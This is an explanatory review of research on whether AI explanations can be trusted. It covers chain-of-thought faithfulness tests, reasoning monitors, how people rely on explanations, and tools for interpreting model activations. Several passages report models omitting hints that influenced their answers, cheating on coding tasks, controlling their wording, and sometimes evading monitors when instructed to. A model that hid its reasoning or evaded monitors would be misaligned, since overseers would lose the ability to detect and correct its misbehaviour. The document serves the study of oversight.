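In the same runs, words related to the hint appeared far more often in the models' reasoning than in their visible answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of cases, only in the answer in 0.5 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used them in its reasoning 93 percent of the time but in none of its 819 answers. The gap may be partly an artefact, since the search included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which long reasoning is more likely to contain by chance. Also, nobody had asked the models to explain themselves in the answer. Still,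 a user who sees only the answer would probably miss most of the disclosures.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The likely cause is a bias towards "yes" or "no" that the arguments did not mention. The rate reached 13 percent for one model in commercial use, but was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. These rates are much lower than those in the hint studies, partly because they count all the questions, while the hint studies count only cases where a hint changed the answer.

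OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by having a second model, the monitor, read its reasoning and judge whether a planted change, such as a hint, had influenced the answer. In other tasks, the monitor had to identify the steps Astra took or whether Astra had cheated on a coding problem. At most lengths, Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra's reasoning was longer, with some exceptions. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical rationale.

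Astra's final answers to these health questions acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's. In Young's results, the answer rarely disclosed anything that the reasoning left out, so it seems safest to check both the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI's scores count both the influences that the monitor detected and the false alarms it avoided, so they are not comparable with Young's percentages. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's recent system cards also describe some unfaithful reasoning in each model, though less in its more powerful ones.

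### Why the tests disagree

The tests look for different faults, and reasoning can have one without the others. Davies and Bearman match each fault to a test.

| Possible fault | Test | Result that suggests the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes reasons for it | Plant a hint that changes the answer | The reasoning does not mention the hint |
| The model needs the extra computation, but the words do not reflect it | Damage or remove part of the reasoning | Performance does not fall as expected |
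| The exact wording carries a hidden code | Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning | Performance falls |

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a broader distinction between contextual tests, which change the input or the written reasoning, and parametric tests, which change the model's weights. All the tests in the table are contextual. Tutek and colleagues introduced a parametric test in 2025 that makes a model unlearn the knowledge behind a single step and checks whether its answer changes. For the town hall question, a contextual test might replace "United States" with "Croatia" in the text, while a parametric test would try to make the model forget which country the town hall is in.

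Contextual tests show whether the reasoning and the answer are consistent, but do not examine what happens inside the model. Parametric tests cover only the knowledge that the reasoning states, so they miss the influence of anything it leaves out. If a model relies on a fact it mentions and also on a professor's hint it doesn't mention, its reasoning would correctly pass the unlearning test and correctly fail the hint test.

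Sun and colleagues examined whether the tests measure a single underlying quality. If so, training a model to do better on one test should also improve its results on the others. The researchers had three models with four to eight billion weights write several chains of thought for each question, scored these with one test, and trained each model towards the highest-scoring ones. Training on the parametric test improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 comparisons (85%), while training on one contextual test improved scores on another in 96 of 144 (67%).

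Some tests seem to conflict. In 8 of 12 comparisons, training models to do well on the test that inserts a mistake into their reasoning made them worse on the rewording test. A model passes the mistake test by changing its answer when the reasoning changes, but it passes the rewording test by keeping its answer. Training that makes a model more sensitive to any change would therefore improve its results on the mistake test and worsen them on the rewording test.

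The average gains were small, around 0.01 to 0.02 on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1, and all the questions were multiple-choice. The experiment also can't show which test is right, so a developer who reports an improvement in "faithfulness" should name the test.

Zaman and Srivastava dispute the hint test. They argue that when reasoning leaves out a hint, it may be incomplete without being unfaithful. On three small models, the hint test marked at least 80 percent of the reasoning as unfaithful. But they also applied the unlearning test to the flagged reasoning of one of these models, Llama-3.2-3B. In at least half of the cases they could test, the reasoning contained a step that mattered to the answer.

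The models also answered each question many times. Gemma-3-4B had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50 percent. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark. This suggests that a single chain of thought often leaves out influences that the model would mention on another run, at least for some kinds of hint.

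The difference between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning matters less to someone looking for a particular influence. Suppose an employer's model ranks an applicant lower because of her age, while its reasoning mentions only her lack of management experience. Her experience may also have affected the ranking, but the reasoning still leaves out what an auditor needs to know. The auditor could run the model several times and read all the chains of thought, or could more directly change her age and see whether the ranking changes, which doesn't require trusting the reasoning. But the auditor has to suspect age first, and reading the reasoning might reveal an influence nobody had thought to test.

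Incomplete reasoning can still help predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, other models tried to predict a model's answers to related questions, with and without its explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them, but the rest stayed wrong. The study reached the same conclusion using chains of thought.

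### When a task needs written reasoning

An overseer can use an incomplete account of a model's computation if it shows enough to notice that something is wrong. The case for monitoring chains of thought is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing things down. An agent that set out to disable a safety check in a large program would have to find the check, work out what depends on it and plan the change. If it can't do all that in its activations, parts of the plan have to appear in the text, where a person or another model could read them.

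The hint experiments provide little evidence about whether written reasoning reveals complicated plans. If a hint says a professor favors an answer, the model can adopt that answer without writing out any steps, so it does not need to mention the hint. Low disclosure rates are a good reason not to rely on written reasoning to reveal simple biases, but a complicated plan may be much easier to see there.

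OpenAI's tests of Astra broadly support this argument. Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a task inside unrelated text.

The comparison with actions matters because watching what an agent does is simpler than monitoring its reasoning. Davies and Bearman argue that keeping reasoning readable is worthwhile only if access to it improves a monitor's performance. They also cite a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI says its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. The controlled comparisons are stronger evidence, because this is the company's own judgement of what might have happened.

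Several changes could weaken the case for relying on written reasoning, and the most basic is that models may need to write less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture also improve this ability. As models become able to do more tasks without written steps, fewer tasks produce reasoning that a monitor can read. Astra can already do many more tasks this way than earlier models.

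Models are also gaining control over what they write. The same research found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, can increase this control, as can training on text from other models. In tests where the instructions restricted the reasoning, for example by banning certain words, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can control its wording can't necessarily conceal its reasoning, and OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies. Still, the company expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to.

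Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable by training on it. If they penalise suspicious statements, the model may learn to leave them out while continuing to misbehave. A company that finds worrying reasoning therefore has to fix the behaviour without simply teaching the model to stop writing about it. Reasoning can also drift away from ordinary language without any such penalty. When OpenAI published examples of reasoning from misbehaving agents, it put plain-language interpretations beside the originals.

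Outsiders can check very little of this. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish some evidence on how readable their models' reasoning is, but none reports a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differ too much for direct comparison. Several developers set some precedent for wider access in early 2026 by sharing raw chains of thought with the evaluation group METR. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified evaluators such access routinely, because nobody can verify a published score without the reasoning it came from.

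## Do explanations help people know when to rely on an answer?

Few users will test whether a model's reasoning is faithful. They read an answer, usually with a few sentences of justification, and decide whether to accept it. Trusting the model more helps them only when the answer is right, so an increase in trust doesn't by itself show that an explanation works.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. In this invented example, someone receives 100 answers, half of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

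| | Accepted, no explanation | Rejected, no explanation | Accepted, with explanation | Rejected, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 correct answers | 35 | 15 | 43 | 7 |
| 50 wrong answers | 20 | 30 | 28 | 22 |

With explanations, the person accepts 71 answers instead of 55. But eight of the extra answers are correct and eight are wrong, so the number of good decisions stays at 65 (35 + 30 before, 43 + 22 after). If the answers are drug doses, accepting a wrong one is probably worse than rejecting a correct one, so the explanations have probably done harm. Measuring only trust or agreement would not have shown this.

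The model's accuracy also affects how useful an explanation appears. If 95 of the 100 answers were correct, a person who accepted all of them would make 95 good decisions, and almost anything that made people agree with the model more often would seem to help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore sets a higher standard, complementary performance, which requires the person and the model together to do better than either would alone.

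They also object to judging reliance by whether each answer turns out to be right. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and a model 99.999 percent, it makes sense for the person to accept the model's answer, even when it turns out to be wrong. They would rather judge whether people rely on whichever is more likely to be right. Counting decisions over many answers, as in the table, reduces the role of luck but can't show whether a particular decision was sensible.

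### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that began with a study of 16 people who answered questions with ChatGPT's help. They agreed with its first reply in 33 of 34 cases when it was right, and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong. They said that explanations and sources affected how much they relied on a reply, and that contradictions made them suspicious.

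The main experiment tested these features on 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Most people in a pilot had got these questions wrong. Each question came with a prepared reply from a fictional model called Theta. The replies varied in whether they were correct, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so half of Theta's answers were wrong, but the participants did not know this.

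"Explanation" here meant the supporting details that chatbots usually give, whether or not they reflect how the model reached its answer. To produce them, the researchers asked ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, is the share of questions that participants got right. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as getting the question right because it left only the right answer.

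| Theta's reply | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Participants right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When the reply had no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by almost 5. When it had no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with correct answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. Sources helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, while explanations mainly made them agree more often. However, no version of the reply made participants much more accurate than guessing, which would have given 50 percent. This was partly because the wrong answers to the questions often sounded more plausible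 than the right ones.

Participants could not tell good explanations from bad ones. When a reply had an explanation but no sources, they rated its justification 5.52 on a seven-point scale if the answer was correct and 5.51 if it was wrong. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. For wrong answers without sources, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 65 percent without an explanation to 28 percent with one.

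Sources alone would not be the best choice for every model, a point Kim and colleagues also make in general terms. If Theta had been right 90 percent of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, they would have got 69 percent of questions right with sources, 72 percent with explanations and 74 percent with both. But they would have got 90 percent right by accepting every answer, so users of a very accurate model need help finding its few errors more than they need encouragement to agree.

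Most participants (189 of 308) never opened any of the sources. When a reply had links but no explanation, participants clicked on at least one link about 28 percent of the time. With an explanation, they did so 25 percent of the time when the answer was correct and 22 percent when it was wrong, though this drop was not clearly significant.

When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source link found the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who ignored the links and 19.5 percent for people who had none. Those who clicked were still wrong in most of these cases, and they took about twice as long per question (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1). People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

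The researchers assigned the links at random, so the overall effect of sources is better established than the reason for it. A source can help a reader check an answer whether or not it caused the model to give that answer. These links were all real and mostly accurate, but irrelevant or invented sources might increase reliance on wrong answers by making them look well supported.

Contradictions also seemed to reduce overreliance. One explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it did not. This evidence is weaker because the contradictions arose naturally in only 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers, rather than being assigned at random. People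 may have doubted those three answers for other reasons.

About 73 percent of participants accepted wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradiction may have done little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which seems worth testing because most participants accepted the answer even when the text beneath it showed it was wrong.

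### Evidence beside the answer

People may check evidence more often when it takes less effort. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) put two documents in the same window as an AI system's verdict on a claim (*Show me the evidence*, also a chapter of Sun's thesis). The 208 participants each judged eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. An open model with 14 billion weights judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage.

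One group also read an explanation of the verdict. A second group read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted. The control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and its certainty. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

The model labeled as false, with 31 percent certainty, a claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The verdict explanation quoted evidence that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation listed matching and conflicting phrases, including the fragment "expended to", and showed whether each made the model more or less certain. One participant described some of these explanations as "very contradictory and confused".

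| Group | Used the verdict when correct | Used the verdict when wrong | Difference (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |

All three groups distinguished correct verdicts from wrong ones about equally well. The small differences between them were not statistically significant, but the researchers had chosen a sample size to detect a medium-sized effect and could have missed a small one. Explaining the uncertainty did not clearly help more than giving a percentage, which takes a second to read. Participants in every group used the verdict more often when the model's certainty was high.

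Participants opened the evidence far more often than in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Having the documents in the same window probably helped, but the task, instructions and time limit also differed. The experiment had no group without documents, so it cannot show how much they improved decisions.

In the control group, which got no explanations, 83 percent of people opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent in the two groups that got them. The explanations may therefore have replaced some reading without making decisions noticeably worse. That would be a modest benefit if it saved time, but it would be dangerous if an explanation quoted the evidence selectively.

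The study's pilot suggests that the explanations were not essential. When asked whether each claim was true, participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the model's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the verdict, so that people would pay attention to the model. For someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true, reading two short documents may be the simplest method, though this would be less practical with long or technical ones.

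Participants also wanted to know where the evidence came from, but the researchers had deliberately hidden this. Some took statistics as a sign of a reliable source, although numbers are easy to invent. Across all participants, people who trusted the system more also used its verdicts more, with a correlation of 0.43, but within each of the three groups the correlation was negative. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so these results are difficult to reconcile.

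### Length and expressed confidence

A user who has no evidence to check has to judge an answer by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate, from a model's explanation, how likely its answer was to be correct. They measured how closely these estimates matched the model's actual accuracy (calibration) and how well they separated correct answers from incorrect ones (discrimination).

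Estimates are well calibrated if they match the share of answers that are correct. They discriminate well if they are higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Someone who says "60 percent" about every answer from a model that is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers to reject. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into ranges and calculated:

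calibration error = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |average estimateₘ − share correctₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of estimates in range *m*, and *N* is the total number. Suppose half of someone's estimates average 90 percent, but only 60 percent of the corresponding answers are correct. The other half average 50 percent, and 50 percent of the corresponding answers are correct. The calibration error is ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15 percentage points.

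When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they mostly overestimated how often the models were right on difficult multiple-choice questions. They were also little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 59 to 60, where guessing gives 50. The probabilities the models had already computed were a better guide, with an AUC of 75 to 78. The models included GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are long out of date, so the exact gap may be different now.

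In a second experiment, each explanation began with a statement that the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer. Some explanations ended there, while others added a brief or long reason. People's estimates of how likely the answer was to be correct rose with the stated confidence. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 54 for long explanations and 57 for the statement of confidence alone.

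The researchers then simulated a system whose wording matched its internal probability by keeping only the responses where the two already matched, for example where a model with a low probability had said it was not sure. For these responses, people were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Nobody used such a system, so a live test could give different results.

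The matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants followed the model in 82 percent of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up, ask an expert or put off the decision.

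*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that explanations of medium length may work best. The researchers asked 24 people, mostly professionals, to judge a model's answers to 15 reasoning problems. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers kept the reasoning but made the conclusion wrong.

| Length of the wrong answer | Estimated chance of spotting the error | 95% interval |
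|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% |

These intervals are wide and overlap. Each problem had only one answer, and the researchers sorted the answers into three lengths afterwards, so each row depends on only two or three problems. The errors in the medium-length answers may have been easier to see. The researchers adjusted for differences between problems, but with so few problems it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The study is a reason to test different lengths, but it does not establish which is best.

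The conclusion contradicted the reasoning, so a careful reader could have found the mistake without any outside knowledge. Some participants did, and one wrote that the breakdown seemed fine until "a switch at the end". But participants often accepted the conclusion, much as Kim and colleagues' participants often accepted the answer about Brazil.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Another approach is to tell people in advance which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people such patterns for GPT-3.5, but this did not make people's answers more accurate when they used the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

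A failure pattern is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the model's errors and if the model fails often enough on questions of that kind. They measure this with two ratios:

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

If a model makes 100 errors and 30 of them are on geometry, the coverage of geometry is 30 percent. If it also gets 60 geometry questions right, the error ratio is 30/60, or 0.5, which means that one in three of its geometry answers is wrong.

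On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five types of problem, which together accounted for 37.6 percent of its errors. GPT-4o had an error ratio that high on only one type, which accounted for 11.2 percent of its errors. This compares only two models, but it suggests that there may be fewer simple warnings to teach people about stronger models. Developers also have to find the error patterns. Asking a language model to describe what the wrong answers had in common produced descriptions closer to the known patterns than the method used in 2023 did, so poor descriptions may partly explain the earlier result.

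Stringham and colleagues then measured success differently. They asked 20 participants whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, without having to answer the questions themselves. The participants then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large.

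The study's design makes this result less certain. It had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because a pilot with paid online workers had produced many unusable responses. The study also used the patterns from 2023, which described a model that is now very old.

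Teaching also led people to apply warnings and reassurances to the wrong questions, apparently because they matched some questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. Accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13 to 87 percent on questions about global facts but fell from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios. Predicting a failure also does not give people the correct answer, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants found too. The teaching could help someone deciding whether to use a model or ask a colleague, but it would be less useful to someone with no alternative.

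People also adjust their reliance when they see a model's record. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents for each successful diagram. The average bid was 27 cents among people who saw one error, 24 cents for three errors and 21 cents for five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. A track record is simpler than an explanation and seems to affect overall reliance, but these average bids do not show whether people learned which tasks to avoid.

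### Making an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve a decision to the extent that they let someone verify the answer, a quality now often called error verifiability. In their main example, a model says whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the model or solve the maze. If the model also draws a path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less work than finding a path.

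If checking were free and perfect, a person could accept every correct answer and work out the rest alone:

combined accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

where *a* is the model's accuracy and *h* is the person's accuracy on the remaining questions. In one of their examples, a model chooses among 1,000 image categories and is right only 10 percent of the time. A person who is right 80 percent of the time would reach 82 percent with its help (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). With no way to tell good answers from bad ones, the same person would do better to ignore the model.

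Some explanations make only one kind of answer easy to check. A valid path through a maze proves that the maze can be solved, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that it can't be. Similarly, a path to a recommended exit doesn't show whether that exit is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, because the person could compare them.

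The same kind of explanation can help people check one answer but not another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to check the answer. But suppose a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. Even if the highlights accurately show what influenced the model, the rest of the review may call the film terrible. To check the classification, the reader has to read the whole review, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

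For someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer, being able to check it matters more than having a faithful explanation of how the model reached it. If a model writes a mathematical proof that a reader can follow, the proof is useful even if it has nothing to do with how the model found the result. A developer who wants to predict the model's future errors would still need a faithful explanation.

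Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments, most of them with older, specialised AI systems. In 24 cases, they judged that the explanations did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of these, the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In the other three, they did outperform it, but they also did so without explanations, when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. In the remaining five cases, the explanations did let people verify the answer, and the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone.

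The pattern is striking, but it includes only five positive cases. The results were also already known when Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, so the perfect match is less impressive than a correct advance prediction would have been.

The newer experiments fit the argument fairly well. In Kim and colleagues' study, the explanations mostly added statements people could not check, while the sources gave them a way to check. Steyvers and colleagues' participants saw an explanation but no evidence, and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. In Warren and colleagues' study, the evidence was easy to check, most people checked it, and adding explanations made little difference.

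The contradictions are harder to explain. Comparing 213 million with two-thirds of 430 million takes a few seconds, yet many people accepted the answer. A quick check helps only if people notice there is something to check and make the effort. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. People who let more of it into their work tended to skip the task instructions and copy whole sections of the replies, while those who let in less tended to read the task carefully and edit what they pasted.

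These are correlations, so preventing people from copying would not necessarily make them more careful. But software could detect such behaviour and prompt people to check the answer only when it occurs, which would interrupt them less often than a warning on every answer.

How much effort checking takes also varies between professions. A lawyer can open a cited case and see whether the model described it accurately, but cannot check in advance whether a judge will accept the argument. In medicine, a list of the readings behind a treatment recommendation does not show whether the treatment will work. Fok and Weld's collection includes experiments on sepsis treatment and on detaining defendants before trial. In both, the explanations listed the factors that influenced the AI, and the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

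Programmers can often check an answer more easily by running the code. A failing test reveals an error even if the model's explanation sounds convincing, but tests can miss errors in cases they don't cover. Fok and Weld's reasoning suggests that an explanation would help a programmer most where tests are weak, for example by pointing to the line that handles an unusual input. The newer experiments used trivia, fact-checking and short exercises, so they don't show whether professionals would benefit in this way.

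## Can language models turn technical findings into explanations people can read?

Most people who have to act on a model's answer can't do much with a table of attribution scores. One strategy in Wu and colleagues' survey is to have a language model explain such findings in plain words. In the simplest version, the language model turns a list of scores into a paragraph. In more ambitious versions, it names the features inside a model or describes that model's activations directly.

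### From scores to sentences

Suppose an employer's model gives the average applicant a 55 percent chance of an interview but gives one applicant 40 percent. An attribution method divides the 15-point difference among three features of her CV.

| Feature | Effect on her chance (points) |
|---|---|
| Two-year gap in employment | −20 |
| Management experience | +10 |
| Degree in an unrelated subject | −5 |

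A language model might write that a job applicant ranked lower mainly because her career break suggests her skills are out of date, although her management experience partly made up for this. The order and direction of the effects are right, but nothing in the scores it was explaining concerns out-of-date skills. The employer's model may have ranked her lower because few applicants with gaps got interviews in its training data. If she believes this explanation, she may pay for a refresher course that makes no difference to her ranking.

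Software can check part of such a paragraph. A second program could try to recover the three scores from it, which would reveal a reversed effect or the missing degree. This check would not catch the claim about skills, because the program would recover the same scores if that claim were removed or replaced with a different reason.

A fixed template ("The gap in employment lowered the estimate by 20 points") avoids the problem and needs no language model. A language model is more useful when there are too many scores for a template, or when readers have follow-up questions. Neither method can correct unfaithful scores.

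Models that are not given scores are often poor at stating what influenced them, but training can help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked whether its answer would change without the hint. The answer changed in about half of the cases, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6 percent. Its F1 score, averaged over "changed" and "unchanged", was 44. Training on the true results raised this to 87, while a Llama model with the same training reached 71 when predicting Qwen's behaviour. However, anyone who can rerun the question without the hint can get the true result directly.

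### Labelling features automatically

Words in a CV already have meanings, but a feature inside a model is only a pattern of numbers until somebody names it. One set of sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features for each layer, far too many for people to label by hand. OpenAI researchers automated the work for the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023, and others later applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. The usual procedure has four steps:

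1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and keep the passages where the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model what these passages have in common. If the feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the label might be "city names".
3. Give another model, called the simulator, the label and some texts, and have it predict how active the feature will be on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

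The score is the average correlation between the two:

score of a label = average over texts of corr(real activation, predicted activation)

For example, a feature might have activations of 9, 0, 8 and 1 on the words "Paris beat Tokyo again". The simulator predicts 10, 0, 10 and 0 from the label "city names", and the correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.99. But the label "capital cities" would lead to the same predictions and the same score. Only a text that mentions a non-capital city, such as New York, could distinguish the two labels.

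A high score means that a label predicts the feature's activity on the texts tested. The label may still describe something that tends to occur alongside the real trigger, in which case it can fail on different texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this limit. The score also doesn't measure how the feature affects the output. AxBench showed that good detection does not guarantee good steering, so a developer who plans to change a feature has to test the effect of the change separately.

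Label scores are usually far from perfect. Li, Guo and colleagues found that, for a sample of Llama features, activations predicted from the published labels had an average correlation of only 0.43 with the actual activations. They then trained Llama to produce a label directly from a feature, without collecting passages for it. Another language model rated how closely the new labels matched the published ones and gave them 76 out of 100, compared with 59 for labels copied from the most similar known feature. The new labels also predicted activations slightly better than the published ones, with a correlation of 0.45, probably because the published labels contain errors.

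The study presents this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings, but having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model. Llama-3.1-8B explained its features better than Qwen3-8B or a much larger Llama model could. But Llama-3-8B, a separate and closely related model, did about as well, and the larger Llama model improved when the researchers first aligned its activations with those of Llama-3.1-8B.

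The search in the first step of the procedure can only find passages that are in the collection. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a model to write texts that activate a given feature. A batch of eight texts activated the intended feature 89 percent of the time, and for 30 percent of features it produced stronger activation than anything in the collection. However, an automatic labeller wrote worse labels from these texts than from ordinary passages, perhaps partly because the generated texts were less varied.

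### Asking questions about activations

A label describes one feature, while an activation combines many. An Activation Oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They give the copy a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and add an activation from the original model at each placeholder:

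**h′** = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖

Here **v** is the activation they are asking about, and **h** is what the oracle has computed at the placeholder. The formula rescales **v** to the length of **h**, so activations from different layers have a similar effect.

Each oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers a question about an instruction in the original model's prompt, such as to act like a pirate. In others, it answers a yes-or-no question about a text. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, which needs no labelled data. Training took 10 hours of processor time on high-end chips for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

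An oracle that reads a model's activations can answer correctly without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. It may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, but a person could just read the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. The better method was right 64 percent of the time using Llama's activations, as was an ordinary copy of Llama that was given only the text and the question.

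The reader may also answer from its own knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers taught a reader facts about invented people but taught the model under study nothing about them, so a faithful reader would have found none of these facts in that model's activations. Yet the method that did better on the currency questions still gave the fact the reader had been taught 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the type of fact. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since the reader had learned a short list of possible foods, sports and so on.

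Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test in the opposite direction. They trained the models under study, but not the oracles, on facts about 100 fictional people. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, the oracles gave the right fact about 14 percent of the time for the open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. Untrained open models scored about 5 percent, so the oracles must have read some information from the activations. But the open models gave the right fact more than 80 percent of the time when asked directly. An oracle makes more sense when a model won't answer honestly, and it matched or beat the best alternative on three of four tests of that kind.

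Better training data seems to help activation oracles. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split models' chains of thought in two and write questions about the second part. The oracle had to answer from activations in the first part, and Claude chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of that part alone. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. However, the oracles still often invented details, and in many cases reading the chain of thought gave the same insight.

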